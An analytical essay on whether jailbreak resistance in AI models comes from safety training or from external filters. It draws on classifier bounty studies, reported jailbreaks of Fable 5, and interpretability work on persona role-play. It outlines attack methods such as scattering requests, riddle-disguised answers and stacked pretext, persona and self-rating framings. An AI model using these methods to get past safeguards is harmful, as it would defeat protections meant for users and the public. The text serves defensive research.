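Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. (It is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character.) The list permits explaining school chemistry, for example, and restricts purifying dangerous chemicals. A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote example questions and answers of both kinds. The team translated and reworded these examples, put some of them inside known types of jailbreak, and used the results to train two filters.

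One filter checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. The second filter keeps estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too high. This filter should be especially useful against role-play because it reads only the answer, so a prompt that gets the model to play a part can't directly influence it.

Without filters, 86% of the jailbreak attempts got past the model. With them, fewer than 5% did, so the filters stopped more than

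(86 − 5) ÷ 86 ≈ 94%

of the attempts that the model would not have refused. This figure pools many kinds of jailbreak, and the share for role-play could be higher or lower. The filters raised refusals on Anthropic's consumer product by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260, and needed 23.7% more computing power.

The study's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more often than the later version, so this result can't be credited to the version that added few refusals.

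Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later found two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer, sometimes as a riddle, so that it looked harmless unless read with the question. Such attacks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

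To fix this, the team built a filter that checks each answer together with its question. They then built a two-stage version that needs less compute, in which a small filter screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter. Attackers in a bounty programme tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

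| Filter design | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in detail similar to an unprotected model |

The combined filter had about half as many high-risk jailbreaks per query as the older design, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, and chance alone would give two or fewer roughly one time in five. The table also makes the two-stage version look more secure than it was, because experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

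The final version also uses probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal states as it writes. This version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, and more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues used different Claude models behind the first two designs in the table. They doubt this affected the comparison much, because they think the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the filter. This is the most direct statement of the case for filters, but it comes from the people who build them and concerns weapons, where Anthropic's filters are strongest.

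Filters were much weaker in 2023. Shen and colleagues tested three external filters on GPT-3.5 against jailbreak prompts that succeeded 68.5% of the time on average. The filters lowered that average by 9.1, 3.0 and 1.9 percentage points. But OpenAI's moderation tool, the best of the three, cut the success rate of the most effective prompts by 43 points. If a filter caused GPT-3.5's sudden resistance that November, it was far stronger than the ones Shen and colleagues could test.

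### What protected Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied on filters for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a filter detects one of these subjects, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the product tells the user. Anthropic set the filters to be cautious, and in its early data they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside partner tested Fable 5 with harmful single-message hacking requests and found that it complied with none of them, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

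Anthropic also trains its models to decline dangerous requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this training as one of several layers and calls the filters "particularly important". The company deliberately sets the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters should then reach only those requests, not the dangerous material.

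Anthropic's reply to Pliny the Liberator's claim about Fable 5 shows how heavily it relies on filters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company as saying that Pliny had coaxed the model to continue despite its refusals, a longstanding limitation of nearly all language models. Anthropic argued that this did not disable the separate filters, which enforce its strongest protections. It also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the published answers. Anthropic may have been minimising an embarrassing claim, but it conceded that persistent users can overcome the model's own refusals.

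The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made faster progress than the public had. SC Media reports that within a few hours the institute had a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended this to attacks in which the model takes several steps with software tools, but it did not complete any long attack from start to finish. Anthropic says that outsiders in a bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is much broader than a jailbreak for single questions in one field. The institute warned that its times do not show how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods.

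After the export restrictions in June, Anthropic trained a new filter against the bypass that Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Training a filter against a reported bypass is patching, much as the blocked-wording view describes, although this filter targets a type of behaviour rather than a particular phrase. The 99% figure does not measure how well the filter handles other techniques.

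Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 is one way to separate the effects of training and filters, because they are the same model except that Mythos 5 has some filters removed. The two did almost equally well in Anthropic's tests of plain harmful requests, so the extra filters made little difference across ordinary kinds of harm. Anthropic says both models generally respond to policy-related prompts much as its earlier models did. On hacking, though, the filters pass so many requests to Opus 4.8 that Fable 5 performs at about the same level as Opus 4.8.

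Franco's results for Fable 5.1 fit this division. Attacks almost never succeeded on phishing and ransomware but often succeeded on psychological manipulation, which is not among the subjects Anthropic listed for Fable 5's filters. Training could have produced the same pattern if Anthropic had focused it on hacking. Filters may also have blocked many of the prompts that Fable 5 left unanswered.

### Training a model to reason about the rules

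The main case for training rests on two OpenAI methods, deliberative alignment and its 2025 successor, safe-completion training. Deliberative alignment has models reason about safety rules, while safe-completion training scores the content of their answers. The best evidence that such training works is that GPT-6 Astra resisted unfamiliar adaptive attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran that test without its product filters, so filters can't explain the gain, although the result may not extend to role-play.

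GPT-OSS-20B is a less encouraging case. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, OpenAI trained this open-weight model with deliberative alignment and an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's. Yet Ntais's newly written framings got past it most of the time, so reasoning about the rules evidently did not protect it from them. GPT-OSS-20B is small, and larger models may do better.

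*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, an April 2026 paper from the security company Aladdin Security, tested the same model with combinations of three ingredients: an educational pretext, an expert persona and an extra task in which the model rates its own answer. It counted how many of seven types of harm each combination got the model to help with.

| Ingredients | Types of harm unlocked | Reported success rate |
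|---|---|---|
| Educational pretext | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Pretext and persona | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Persona and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Pretext and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The researchers conclude that safety training teaches a model to resist familiar techniques separately but not together. The figures are suggestive at most, because with only seven types of harm, a gap as large as one against five would occur by chance about one time in ten, by a standard test. The researchers think the extra tasks make the model reason less about safety, but the study did not measure this.

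Adding the persona to the strongest pair gained nothing, so this result isn't mainly about role-play either. In the larger study by Chowdhury and colleagues, a persona added a good deal to other ingredients, so its value seems to depend on what it is combined with.

The paper recommends defences outside the model, including a check for unusually complex prompts. Such a check might catch many jailbreaks, but it would also flag prompts from people who write elaborate games.

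### What happens inside open models during role-play

Researchers can look inside open-weight models and change how they work, which lets them study resistance with no company filter in the way. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from reviewers to ghosts, and recorded its internal states. They then calculated a direction that separates the model's default character from the others:

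Assistant Axis = average state as the default assistant − average state when playing a role

A model's position on this axis shows how close it is to its usual character. Lu and colleagues asked the models to play a role in one message, then asked them a harmful question in the next. The further the role had moved a model from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

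Jailbreaks built on personas succeeded against the models 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, while the same kinds of question, asked without a persona, got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model towards the assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there.

They then tried to tighten the tether on Qwen and Llama with a method called activation capping. If *h* is the model's internal state, *v* the axis and τ (tau) the lowest position allowed, the method replaces *h* with

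*h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Suppose the axis has length 1 and the limit is 10. A state at position 12 stays unchanged, because 12 − 10 is positive and the minimum is therefore 0. A state at position 6 gives 6 − 10 = −4, so the method adds four units of the axis and moves the state to 10. The state can still vary in every other direction.

Capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Given the original success rates, a cut of that size would still leave 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. The result may also slightly overstate the effect, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using jailbreaks from the same collection. None of the four tests covered fiction, and capping could make a model's fiction duller, because requests to write in a particular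 voice were among those that moved models away from the assistant persona.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (September 2026), Bosco and Srinivasan instead found the direction in a model's internal states that leads it to refuse, and strengthened that direction whenever a detector judged a prompt harmful. The table shows the results for Falcon-Mamba-7B, a small open-weight model.

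| Attack | Success rate without the change | Success rate with refusal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Dictating how the answer begins | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |

Persona role-play was the hardest to stop. With refusal strengthened, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13, but some then returned to the character and gave the harmful content anyway. On another model, Mistral-7B, strengthening refusal raised the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 78.0%.

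Bosco and Srinivasan concluded that the persona was a separate problem from weak refusal. In a simpler set-up on Falcon-Mamba, strengthening refusal alone left the jailbreak success rate at 38.0%, and suppressing the persona alone left it at 79.5%. Doing both reduced it to 17.5%. On Mistral-7B, the combined fix cut the success rate of a role-play based on AIM's Machiavellian character from 97% to 5% in a single run, but it cut the rate for ordinary persona role-play only from 86% to 51%. The fix did not carry over to two models with other designs.

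A simple filter that replaced each flagged answer with a fixed refusal might have done better against the personas, because it would have given the model no chance to return to character. The detector had probably caught nearly all the role-plays, since strengthening refusal on every prompt, whether or not the detector flagged it, gave the same 30.0% on Falcon-Mamba.

Detectors can also react to the jailbreak template instead of the request inside it. On one model, the detector missed every harmful request placed inside a DAN prompt. On several others, a detector trained only on plain prompts flagged every harmless prompt placed inside a jailbreak template. GPT-3.5 made the second mistake in November 2023, and these results show that a filter could have caused it. Adding harmless questions inside jailbreaks to the detector's training data fixed the problem in all but one case.

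### Why open models cannot settle the matter for closed ones

These studies suggest that small and mid-sized open models, even after safety training, can recognise a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Bosco and Srinivasan's detectors could distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the internal states of five base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. The detectors scored between 0.89 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If models learn to recognise harm mostly in pretraining, safety training mainly has to connect that recognition to refusal, and a persona seems to weaken the connection.

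The leading closed models may have a much stronger connection, because their developers have spent more on safety training than the makers of most small open models. Outsiders can't inspect these models' internal states to check. Researchers also applied capping and strengthened refusal while the models ran. The results show what could reduce role-play jailbreaks, but not how OpenAI or Anthropic reduced them.

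The probes in Anthropic's latest filters make it even harder to separate the effects of training from those of filters. They read the internal states of the model they guard, so they depend on what that model has learned about harm. A product could therefore resist a jailbreak because its filter acted on the model's own recognition of harm, even though the model itself would have answered.

Timm and colleagues recommend both kinds of protection. They advise developers to monitor a model's reasoning and internal states, filter its inputs and outputs separately, and train it so that users can't redefine its role, as alter-ego prompts try to do. They warn against relying on text filters alone, because attackers can disguise the text. They attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI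 with ChatGPT Agent that July.

Testing a closed model on the same new role-plays with its filters on and then off would separate the effect of training from that of the filters, but only a developer can easily do this. Sharma and colleagues published such a comparison in early 2025 for jailbreaks in general, on one type of weapon. A current comparison for role-play, covering harms such as fraud and manipulation as well as weapons, would show how much of the gains come from training.
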